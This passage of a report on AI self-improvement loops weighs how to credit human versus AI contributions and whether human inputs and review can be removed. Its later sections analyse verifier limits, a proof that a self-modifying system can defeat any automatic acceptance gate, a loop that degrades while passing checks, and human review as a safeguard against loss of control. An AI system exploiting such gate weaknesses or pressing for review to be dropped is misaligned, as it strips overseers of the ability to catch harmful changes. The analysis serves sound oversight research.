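| Good machine-written problems available | 12.83 | 1.33 | 5.83 | 36% |

The people did the same work in all three rows. The share of credit for their problems is smaller in the last row only because a substitute has become available. That row's baseline is sensible for a forecast, but poor for deciding who deserves recognition for work they did before the substitute existed.

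Some decisions don't require dividing credit into shares. A laboratory deciding whether to keep paying for human-written problems needs to know how much performance drops when they are replaced. The drop is 10 points with crude replacements and 3 with good ones.

### Five kinds of evidence

The invented example gives the result for every combination of parts. Researchers working with real loops usually know only a few of these results and have to combine several kinds of evidence.

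| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | How far the result falls without a part | How to divide gains that need several parts |
| Swapping a part | Whether the choice of part matters | Whether the loop needs a part of that kind |
| Equal-budget comparison with people | Who does better with the same resources | Who supplied the ideas that both sides used |
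| Log of interventions | Who changed what, and when | How much each change mattered |
| Count of labour or cost | What people and computers spent | What the spending achieved |

Ablation gives the most direct evidence about causes, but testing every combination of parts quickly becomes expensive. Each main ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $10,000. At that price, testing all 1,024 combinations of ten parts once would cost about $10 million. Researchers therefore tend to remove one part at a time, which measures how much worse the loop performs without that part, not the part's share of the credit. Some parts also can't be removed cleanly, such as the base model, without which the loop has nothing to improve.

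The choice of test problems also matters. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent in which one part writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. The paper compares Aletheia with Deep Think, an agent on the same base model without this arrangement. Deep Think solved 8 of 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, using about twice as much computing. This suggests the human-designed arrangement helped. But the test included only Aletheia's successes, so Deep Think could at best have equalled it. Deep Think might have solved some of the 687 other problems Aletheia had attempted.

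### Swapping the designer in ReVision3D

Swapping a part can show whether a result depends on one particular model. *ReVision3D* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns to find tumours and other lesions in CT scans. A language model, called the designer, proposes changes to the system. It can change which views of the scan the system examines, which parts of its vision network to train and how, and how to combine findings from different images. People fixed this list of options, the scoring formula and the rule for accepting a change. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of lesions found, averaged over four limits on false alarms.

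For the last kind of change, combining findings, Lee and colleagues tried four designers: Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and two Gemini models. Each started from the same three versions of the system. All twelve runs produced an accepted improvement, with gains of 0.033 to 0.091. Final scores from the same starting version differed by at most 0.011. On the liver scans, the differences of 0.004 and 0.005 correspond to finding one more lesion out of 60 at one of the four limits.

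Lee and colleagues suggest that a fixed external evaluation makes the loop less dependent on the model that proposes changes. Their results support this for combining findings, but they don't show that the model contributed little. All four models improved the score, but all were capable, and a much weaker one might have failed. No run replaced the model with a person or a simple random search. The scores are also not an independent test, because they come from the same patients whose scans determined which changes to accept.

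The swap also left out the kind of change that produced the largest improvement, which was training more of the vision network. Only Claude Opus 5 acted as designer in the search that led to that improvement, so the experiment cannot show whether another model would have found it.

### Comparisons, logs and labour

*ReVision3D* also compares human and machine choices. On liver scans from patients kept aside for testing, the vision network found 25% of the lesions when trained with a hand-chosen setting and 79% when trained with Claude's choice, with at most one false alarm for every two patients. Most of the difference may reflect search rather than better judgement. Claude started from the hand-chosen setting, which trained 4 of the network's 24 blocks. It could propose a change, see its score and propose another, and it ended up training all 24. A person with the same number of trials and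 the same computing power might have done so too.

In a fair comparison, both sides get the same feedback and the same budget. Anthropic's comparison of its agents with 28 researchers did not meet this standard. Even a fair comparison would show only which side did better, not who deserves credit for the published research that both had read.

Logs can help divide credit if they record authorship consistently. In one table, Lee and colleagues list each accepted change to the liver system and who made it. They credit a training recipe that scored 0.529 to the designer. In another table, they list a recipe with that score as hand-designed. They describe the next step, on the vision network, as done by hand based on the designer's diagnosis.

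The liver system's score rose from 0.379 to 0.608 over the series. The steps credited to the language model alone account for 43% of that rise if the recipe was its work, and 14% if it wasn't. The log also needs to record who decided what to work on next. *ReVision3D* includes a rule for choosing which part of the system to revise, but Lee and colleagues wrote that rule after the experiments, so it did not determine the order in which they were run.

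Eurisko's frames recorded their creators, and its command for storing a value could also take a justification for the change. Lenat wanted the program itself to use these records, for example to notice patterns in everything one person had entered.

Counts of labour are easier to collect but also easier to misread. If credit were divided by hours, the short hint that led AlphaEvolve to much better Nikodym sets would receive almost none. Hours and costs are more useful for forecasting, because they show what a laboratory would have to pay to repeat the work.

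### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Feng and colleagues use three broad levels of autonomy instead of percentages. Level H is primarily human work, level C is collaboration in which humans and AI both make essential contributions, and level A is work whose core mathematics came from AI without essential human intervention. They separately rate the mathematical importance of the result from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough).

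Rating autonomy and importance on separate scales prevents readers from mistaking autonomy for importance. Feng and colleagues rate a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry, as A2, meaning essentially autonomous and good enough to publish. Aletheia also found new solutions to four Erdős problems or parts of them. These are level A too, but the team's experts judged none of them substantial enough for a research paper.

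The levels work less well as descriptions of cause. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own, the work counts as level H even if it would never have happened without the conversation. Another paper rated H uses an argument from Aletheia that gave a better bound than any human attempt. Feng and colleagues justify the rating partly by saying that the human authors could have supplied the AI's contributions themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the better bound, although Aletheia's argument was only a small part of the paper.

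People wrote the final text of all these papers, including the one rated A2, and are their only authors. Feng and colleagues explain that an author is accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and that only people can bear this responsibility. Authorship therefore identifies who is responsible for the result, which may differ from who produced it.

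The team uses human-AI interaction cards to show how the work proceeded. A card lists the main requests and responses in order and links to the full prompts and outputs. The eigenweights card has three requests, each for a different family of cases, and Aletheia answered all three correctly. A card for a paper on networks shows, by contrast, that Gemini Deep Think proved one inequality, Aletheia outlined a proof of a harder one, and the human authors worked out the details and devised some simpler proofs.

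The cards begin when someone asks the question, so they leave out how people found a question worth asking. The eigenweights problem came from earlier research by Tony Feng and two colleagues, who had included a special case whose answer they knew in an internal benchmark. An earlier model's solution was better than their own, which encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general problem. The paper was one of several that grew out of successes in a wider benchmarking effort, where most problems had no progress. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a good sense of what AI can do may currently be important for finding such successes.

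A level also leaves out the work of sorting results. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems and returned 212 answers that it marked as potentially correct. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of these and found that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem as Erdős had intended it. Feng and colleagues report this, but a reader who saw only the label "A" beside one solution would not know about it.

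Scales from different groups are not interchangeable. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the highest level, 4, still includes periodic human review and changes to the plan. In *AutoResearch AI* (2026), level 4 means that AI also has the authority to validate results, and work that depends on human verification belongs at level 2. The same project could therefore be at level 4 on the first scale and level 2 on the second.

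A single autonomy level can also hide differences within a project. *ZGCM-1* (2026) rates AI's autonomy separately for each research task. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, where AI works independently towards goals that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never exceeded level 3. These ratings are the main contributors' own informed judgements, not measurements, but they are more informative than one rating for the whole project.

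### Did Claude discover the enzyme system?

A dispute in September 2026 showed that credit can depend heavily on what happened before a prompt. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a repeating DNA pattern beside the enzyme's gene. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that its connection with the pattern was new. Nobody has yet established what the system does.

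Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes in a huge DNA database. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 enzymes. Further narrowing left the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed the repeats. The article doesn't make clear whether agents or people did the narrowing, which matters because Anthropic said the discovery needed "only high-level direction from our scientists".

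Other accounts of the human role also differ. An article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, *Лаборатория Anthropic совершила научный прорыв, что затмевает легендарную технологию CRISPR* ("Anthropic's laboratory has made a scientific breakthrough that eclipses the legendary CRISPR technology"), says that humans only wrote the initial request and checked the results in the laboratory. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, adds that the scientists gave Claude five example enzymes and did not describe their exact prompts. Examples can be a weak or strong hint, depending on how closely they resemble what the search finds.

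Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published the work, but Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system. He had also told Claude about the repeats and about an analysis of data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later analysed too. The New York Times reviewed messages and other material that seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

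Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. If this is correct, it rules out the route that worried Mestre most. Information could still have reached Claude in other ways, such as through a patent covering the enzymes, filed in 2023 by a company that Mestre had advised, though the report doesn't say whether the filing described the repeats. Claude may also have found the pattern independently, since both groups were working with public data, and Mestre accepted that coincidences happen.

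If Mestre's records are accurate, his group should get credit for finding the system first, even if Claude never saw his work. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, told the New York Times that he and others had known about Mestre's work for years. So Anthropic could be wrong to call the finding new and still be right that Claude made it with little direction.

Finding out whether Mestre's work influenced Claude requires different evidence. Anthropic could check the training data for passages from his drafts and the patent, and repeat the search with a model trained before he shared the work. If the older model succeeded, that would show that his conversations with Claude were unnecessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model may just be less capable.

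One successful search can't show how often others will succeed, so Anthropic would need to run many more to predict whether Claude can make such discoveries without expert help. Preferably, these would cover enzymes that no user had discussed with Claude, and some should start without the five examples.

### A minimum record

For work at levels C and A, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and the outputs that contain the AI's essential new ideas. The enzyme dispute shows that outsiders sometimes need more, because even a complete conversation would not reveal what Claude had learned before it began. A minimum record would contain:

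| Entry | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Claim | What the system did, and the baseline for any share or gain |
| Starting material | Model version and training cut-off, seed data, examples, expert advice, and any known route by which the answer could have reached the model |
| Instructions | The exact prompts, scaffold and verifier, and who wrote them |
| Interventions | Each change during or between runs, with its time, author and reason |
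| Attempts | All runs and problems, including failures, and who chose what to report |
| Checks | Who or what tested correctness and novelty, and any disagreement |
| Comparison | Results with a human input removed or replaced, over several runs, or a statement that nobody tried this |
| Resources | Hours of human work by type, and the computing used |

The first seven entries are evidence about causes. The authorship details and the novelty check also help others decide who deserves recognition, and the comparison and the resources help them predict what the system could do with fewer people.

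The record should be a fixed, dated copy. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites the public archive of Aletheia's prompts and outputs as it stood on 2 May 2026. The archive had grown since its release in February, and its description lists two outputs that Aletheia did not produce. Without a dated copy, later readers could not tell which files supported the original claim.

Developers cannot publish the whole record, since it may include users' conversations or confidential data. They could let an independent reviewer examine those parts and publish the findings. In the enzyme case, a reviewer could check the training data for Mestre's unpublished drafts without making the data or the drafts public.

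## Could the human inputs be dispensed with?

A record of what people contributed to one loop doesn't show whether the next loop will need people. Some prominent AI researchers expect most human inputs to disappear as computing gets cheaper. There are three arguments that some must remain: a loop can't learn more than its verifier's feedback conveys, somebody has to decide what counts as improvement, and every checker needs another checker. Each argument identifies something a loop needs, but people aren't always the only possible source of it.

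### The case that human inputs are temporary

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods that could exploit more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did much better.

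Jeff Clune, who later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, applied similar reasoning to the design of AI itself. In 2019 he proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would discover their own network designs and learning rules and generate their own training environments. He cited biological evolution as a precedent, since it produced human intelligence without a designer.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, extend the case to current systems. They argue that imitating people can't take an AI system far beyond what people already know. They expect agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world instead of human ratings.

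Yang and colleagues add that expert labelling is expensive, and that human feedback becomes less informative as models approach human ability. As an example of a model taking over a human job, they cite Craw4LLM, which scores web pages by their likely value for training and uses the scores to choose which pages to visit next. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting 21% of the pages.

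AlphaZero succeeded without human games, another case of a machine replacing a human input. Even many such cases don't prove that machines can replace the remaining inputs, and people still chose the goal in all of them.

### Inputs that disappear, last or move

A human input can become less costly in three ways, which have different implications for whether people will be needed later.

| What happens | Example | When people may have to return |
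|---|---|---|
| A machine replaces the input | Craw4LLM chooses which web pages to collect | The replacement does badly on new material |
| People make it once and loops reuse it | A proof checker | The loop takes on work that the checker can't express |
| It moves to a higher level | People write principles for generating verifiers, not the verifiers themselves | The principles turn out to be wrong or incomplete |

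A human input can seem to have disappeared when it has only moved to a higher level. In the method of Xu and colleagues, the verifier changes as the system improves, but only in its criteria and how it combines the scores. The language model that applies the criteria, the software that runs the verifier, the procedure for diagnosing weaknesses and the examples used to choose the best verifier all stay fixed.

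Moving a human input up a level can still save a great deal of work, because one principle may govern thousands of verifiers. The human work per improvement could therefore fall towards zero even if a few human decisions remained. For most practical purposes, those who believe the inputs are temporary need to show only that this work could fall towards zero. The arguments that human inputs are necessary concern whether some human decisions must remain.

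### Can a loop learn more than its verifier can tell it?

Suppose a model has to learn the four-digit code of a lock. Training on its own guesses won't help, no matter how long it continues, because the guesses don't depend on the real code. If it can try codes on the lock, each failed attempt rules out one code, and a systematic search will succeed after about 5,000 attempts on average.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) expresses the first situation as a general limit. Let X be the ability the model is trying to acquire, P its parameters before a round of self-training and P′ its parameters afterwards. If the model generates its own data and trains on them without any other signal about X, then:

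I(X; P′) ≤ I(X; P)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The limit follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem by which processing data cannot add information about something outside the data.

Many working loops don't meet the theorem's condition, because they use outside evidence such as an answer key, a Python interpreter or a laboratory instrument. The verifier can be as simple as a lock that opens or stays shut. Such a lock provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but a loop can make millions of attempts. The limit therefore depends on the total amount of relevant evidence that enters the loop, which doesn't have to come from people.

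R-Zero comes closer to the closed situation because it labelled its questions by a vote among the model's own answers. Its larger model still improved for three rounds before declining. The theorem allows this because mutual information measures how much information the parameters contain, not how easily the model can use it.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop this point into the best reply to the information argument. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in any Go position from the rules alone, so by this standard AlphaZero learned almost nothing from its millions of games. Real systems have limited computing power, so computation can create information they can use.

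Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The rules don't define any objects, but patterns emerge that move across the grid and collide. An observer with unlimited computing power could calculate every cell, but one with limited computing power can make better predictions by learning what kinds of object appear and how they behave. Epiplexity is their term for the structure that a limited observer can extract from data.

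This reply works for mathematics and games, where the rules already determine the answers. It doesn't work for questions such as what a lock's code is or whether a new drug is safe, because calculation alone can't supply a missing fact about the world. Finzi and colleagues also caution that their measure doesn't show whether the structure a model has learned is useful for any particular task.

### The generation-verification gap

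A model can improve using its existing knowledge if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines this generation-verification gap by comparing how often a single answer is correct with how often a verifier picks a correct answer from several attempts. The verifier can be a majority vote.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. A vote among many attempts will almost always select the correct answer, so training on that answer should help. If the model instead makes one particular mistake 60% of the time, the vote will select that mistake and training will reinforce it. The loop improves the model overall only if the gains on the first kind of question outweigh the losses on the second.

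*Mind the Gap* (2024) gives a more general definition, in which the generator and verifier can be the same model or different ones. It also notes that the generator must produce varied answers. If a model always gives its most probable answer, even a perfect verifier has nothing to choose from.

The gap may also shrink as a loop uses it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a theory in which self-improvement makes a model's generation and verification converge. In its experiments with invented facts, models showed a clear gap only when their exposure to a fact during training fell within a certain range. It also cites cases from other kinds of task where models were better at generating than at verifying. A loop that relies only on the model to check its own answers may therefore stop improving, while an exact outside checker can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

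### An experiment without a teacher

An exact checker still doesn't guarantee that a model gains new abilities, because it can only approve answers the model produces. Researchers study this with pass@K, the share of problems a model solves at least once in K attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is about 34% with 8 attempts and 96% with 64.

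Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time. In this invented example, a model faces two problems:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

The trained model does much better than the original when each gets one attempt. With 64 attempts each, the original does better, because training has almost eliminated the approach that solved problem B. Researchers call this reversal a crossover.

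Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested for a crossover in a loop where no person or larger model judged the answers. The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had to write short programs that rearrange text, such as one that turns a full name into initials. Software created each task by generating a random program and running it on made-up names, dates, email addresses and codes. The model saw two examples of the input and output, and its program also had to work on hidden examples.

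An interpreter ran the model's programs and checked the results exactly. In each round, the model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi trained the next version only on the programs that passed. The original program behind a task never served as training material. After two rounds, Strozzi compared the model with its starting version on two sets of 200 tasks:

| | Easier tasks, pass@8 | Easier tasks, pass@64 | Harder tasks, pass@8 | Harder tasks, pass@64 |
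|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the starting model was ahead at 64 attempts every time, on both sets of tasks. The average gain in pass@8 also shrank, from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

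Strozzi distinguishes amplification, which makes a model's existing abilities easier to use, from compounding, in which gains accelerate or the model surpasses what its starting version could do with many attempts. The loop met neither condition for compounding, so he concludes that it only amplified existing abilities.

The evidence for this loop is good but narrow, since it comes from one small model, one kind of task and two rounds of training. Strozzi also suggests that the exact interpreter may have contributed to the result, because the loop rewarded only correct programs that the model could already find and gave it no incentive to explore. The trained model might also have solved a few tasks that the starting model never could, which an average can hide. Although nobody judged the answers, a person had designed the programming language, the interpreter and the task generator. People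 make these inputs once, and a loop can reuse them indefinitely.

### Can longer or broader training add new abilities?

Strozzi contrasts his results with ProRL, a study by Liu and colleagues that used reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. Their trained model did better than its base model however many attempts the two were given. It also solved problems the base model never had, including graph-colouring problems larger than those it was trained on.

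Such results depend on how thoroughly researchers test the base model. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it will fail every attempt in a run of 64 about 94% of the time. In Strozzi's experiment, the model solved none of the tasks of some kinds when only three to five examples were available, but it solved 5% to 38% of them in larger samples.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict standard that counts a capability as new only if the model solves a problem its base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. No experiment can run unlimited attempts, and a model that gives every possible token a nonzero probability might eventually produce almost any answer. A fixed, realistic number of attempts is therefore a more useful standard.

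*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes evidence on both sides. When training continued for another 2,000 steps after scores had apparently levelled off, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even on a lenient measure that separated reasoning from formatting. In a separate test, the researchers gave the base model 64 attempts at each of 29 problems that a model had got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 at least once.

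*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when the base model's original training had left room for improvement on the task and the new problems were at the edge of its ability. Ordinary mathematics and programming tests often leave too little room for improvement because base models have already seen so much similar material.

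A loop can meet the second condition without people choosing each problem. R-Zero's Challenger, for example, looks for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree. But if the model never solves a problem, the usual method has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems where new reasoning would be most valuable. A stronger teacher can help by supplying solutions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on such a teacher's output increases pass@K, but this brings back an outside source of ability and whatever human work went into it.

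Self-training can therefore add abilities under some conditions, and Strozzi's result is not a general law. Neither side has yet shown a language-model loop that keeps accelerating over many rounds without new outside inputs.

### Who says what counts as better?

Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as producing something better according to some evaluator. But a rising score doesn't show that the evaluator measures something worth having.

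Biological evolution is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a person must set the goal. Organisms that left more descendants became more common, and over billions of years this produced eyes, wings and human intelligence without anyone writing a scoring formula. Clune's proposal relies on this example, which does show that a process can produce great abilities that nobody specified.

Evolution did not select for usefulness to people, though. It also produced parasites, and most lineages died out. A laboratory that copied it would probably want systems that cure diseases or write reliable software, not whatever reproduces best in a simulation. It would also need to choose the simulation and decide which resulting systems to keep. Evolution is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that ability requires a human specification, but a weaker one to the claim that useful ability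 requires it.

Silver and Sutton suggest a way to make the specification much smaller. A user might ask an agent to improve their fitness, and the system could build a reward from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user later felt worse, that feedback could change how the system combined the measurements. People would supply a broad goal and occasional corrections instead of a detailed rubric for every action.

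A loop could also rewrite its own criteria. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which works towards a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which has no such standard. Without a fixed standard, "better" may mean something different in each round. A system could keep changing and even become more capable, but whether people should call this improvement would depend on a judgement from outside the loop.

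### Who checks the checker?

A second verifier can check the first, but it can be wrong too. More verifiers help only if they contribute something new.

Suppose a model's answer has a 20% chance of being correct, and a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the checker accepts the answer, the chance that it is correct rises to about 53%. If a second checker with the same error rates also accepts it, the chance rises to about 84% if the two checkers' errors are independent, but stays at 53% if the second always repeats the first one's verdict.

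*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that checkers using the same evidence, however many there are, can't make a more reliable decision than the best one possible from that evidence. A second checker can still help if the first used the evidence badly, but once the checkers have extracted everything relevant, only new evidence can help.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a different limit, that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement to a system and nothing else. Such a gate is a program that must accept or reject every proposed change. Suppose the existing system fails a task. Its proposed replacement can contain a copy of the gate, run that copy on the whole replacement, and then fail the task if the verdict is to accept or succeed if the verdict is to reject. The gate therefore either accepts a replacement that is not an improvement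 or rejects one that is.

Adding random choices to the gate or hiding its code doesn't remove the problem. Hiding the code makes the troublesome replacement harder to build, but the replacement still exists in principle.

The proof assumes that programs can run for unlimited time. If the gate limits each program's running time and considers a fixed number of proposals, it can test them all. The replacement that defeats the gate in the proof would have to run the whole testing procedure inside itself, so it would exceed the time limit and score nothing. The gate therefore works, but only for performance within the limit.

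Moser and colleagues show how a loop can get worse while passing every such test. Suppose a system solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast and causes another to fail:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate records five improvements in a row while the system loses half of its abilities. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss, and software could run that test on a schedule.

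Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person. This leaves room for human oversight but doesn't prove that people would do better. People misjudge changes too, and nobody has shown that they can recognise every real improvement. Anyone who rejected automatic gates because the theorems show they are imperfect would have to reject most human reviewers for the same reason.

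The regress can stop in practice without a perfect judge. People can examine a proof checker thoroughly once and then use it for any number of proofs. A gate that accepts a change only with a valid proof of improvement would never approve a bad one, provided that the checker is sound and the statement being proved means what its authors intended. However, Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

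Testing against the physical world can also stop the regress. Whether a new battery holds its charge doesn't depend on what a model predicted. The measurement can still be wrong, and Zenil and colleagues warn that even an independent evaluator can fail. But a faulty voltmeter is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a faulty language model, and checking it against other instruments can expose the fault. People currently do much of this calibration, but nothing in the argument implies that only people could.

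### How a small human share can limit speed

Even if no human input is necessary in principle, a small one can slow a loop considerably for as long as it remains, as human review of code does at Anthropic. Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. Suppose people do 10% of the work in a research project and machines do 90%, and each step must finish before the next can start:

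research speed = 1 ÷ (0.1 ÷ H + 0.9 ÷ M)

H and M are the speeds of the human and machine work compared with today, so the research speed starts at 1. If the machines become 100 times as fast and the people don't, it rises to only 9.2. No increase in machine speed can take it past 10. The result is very different if machines can do the people's work as well:

| Machine speed | Human step required, 10% of the work | Human step required, 1% of the work | Machines can substitute fully |
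|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 50 | 90 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 91 | 900 |

The last column assumes that machine output can be added to the 10% that people contribute. In the other two columns, more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Reducing the human share from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from 10x to 100x, so automating the last few human steps could matter more than speeding up the many steps that machines already do.

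Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a formula of the same kind for two necessary parts of an AI training process. If AI improves only one part, progress speeds up temporarily until the other part limits it. They suggest that people could be a bottleneck if agents lack research "taste", but they also list data and computing power, both for experiments and for training. One of these might therefore still limit progress after people are removed from the loop.

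### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

1. The return to research is how fast training methods become more efficient compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it to 1.
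2. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale.
3. The effect of capability on research is the proportional increase in research effort from a gain of one point on that index. Nobody has measured it directly.

The third quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

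The fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes the conclusion safer. The threshold is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that training methods become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that figure and leaving the other values unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

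Two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" in a July research note for METR (2026). They said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming.

Direct tests of AI research suggest that easy improvements may run out quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, since several researchers have observed that agents mostly find the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder reports a METR test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. Six AI models then tried to improve a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 of computing each, and made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human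 work costing the same amount would have produced a gain of about 4%, at about $2,500 for each further 1%.

Other evidence suggests the human share is shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Choosing what to try next is one of the steps that people might otherwise delay.

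An acceleration might also affect only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in work that software can check easily, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Loops could then need very few people in those fields but still depend on people elsewhere.

### When people stay by choice

People may take part in a loop that would work without them. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can match or exceed human researchers' improvements at the same cost. They point out that people might still do automatable work because of regulation or slow adoption. A company can also remove people whose work still matters.

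A laboratory can test whether a human step is technically necessary with an ablation, which means removing the step and measuring the results. If nothing gets worse, the step was unnecessary for performance, but the laboratory may still have good reasons to keep it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, the risk of people losing control might increase, and securing and monitoring the systems would become more important.

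A human decision kept as a safeguard doesn't have to make the model more capable. A reviewer might approve 99 changes out of 100 and add nothing to any benchmark score, but could still stop the one change the laboratory would regret. An ablation that measured only the score would show no contribution from this reviewer.

Human review slows the loop, which can't complete its cycles faster than people can review them. A laboratory under pressure from competitors might therefore drop the review even if reviewers were still catching serious faults.
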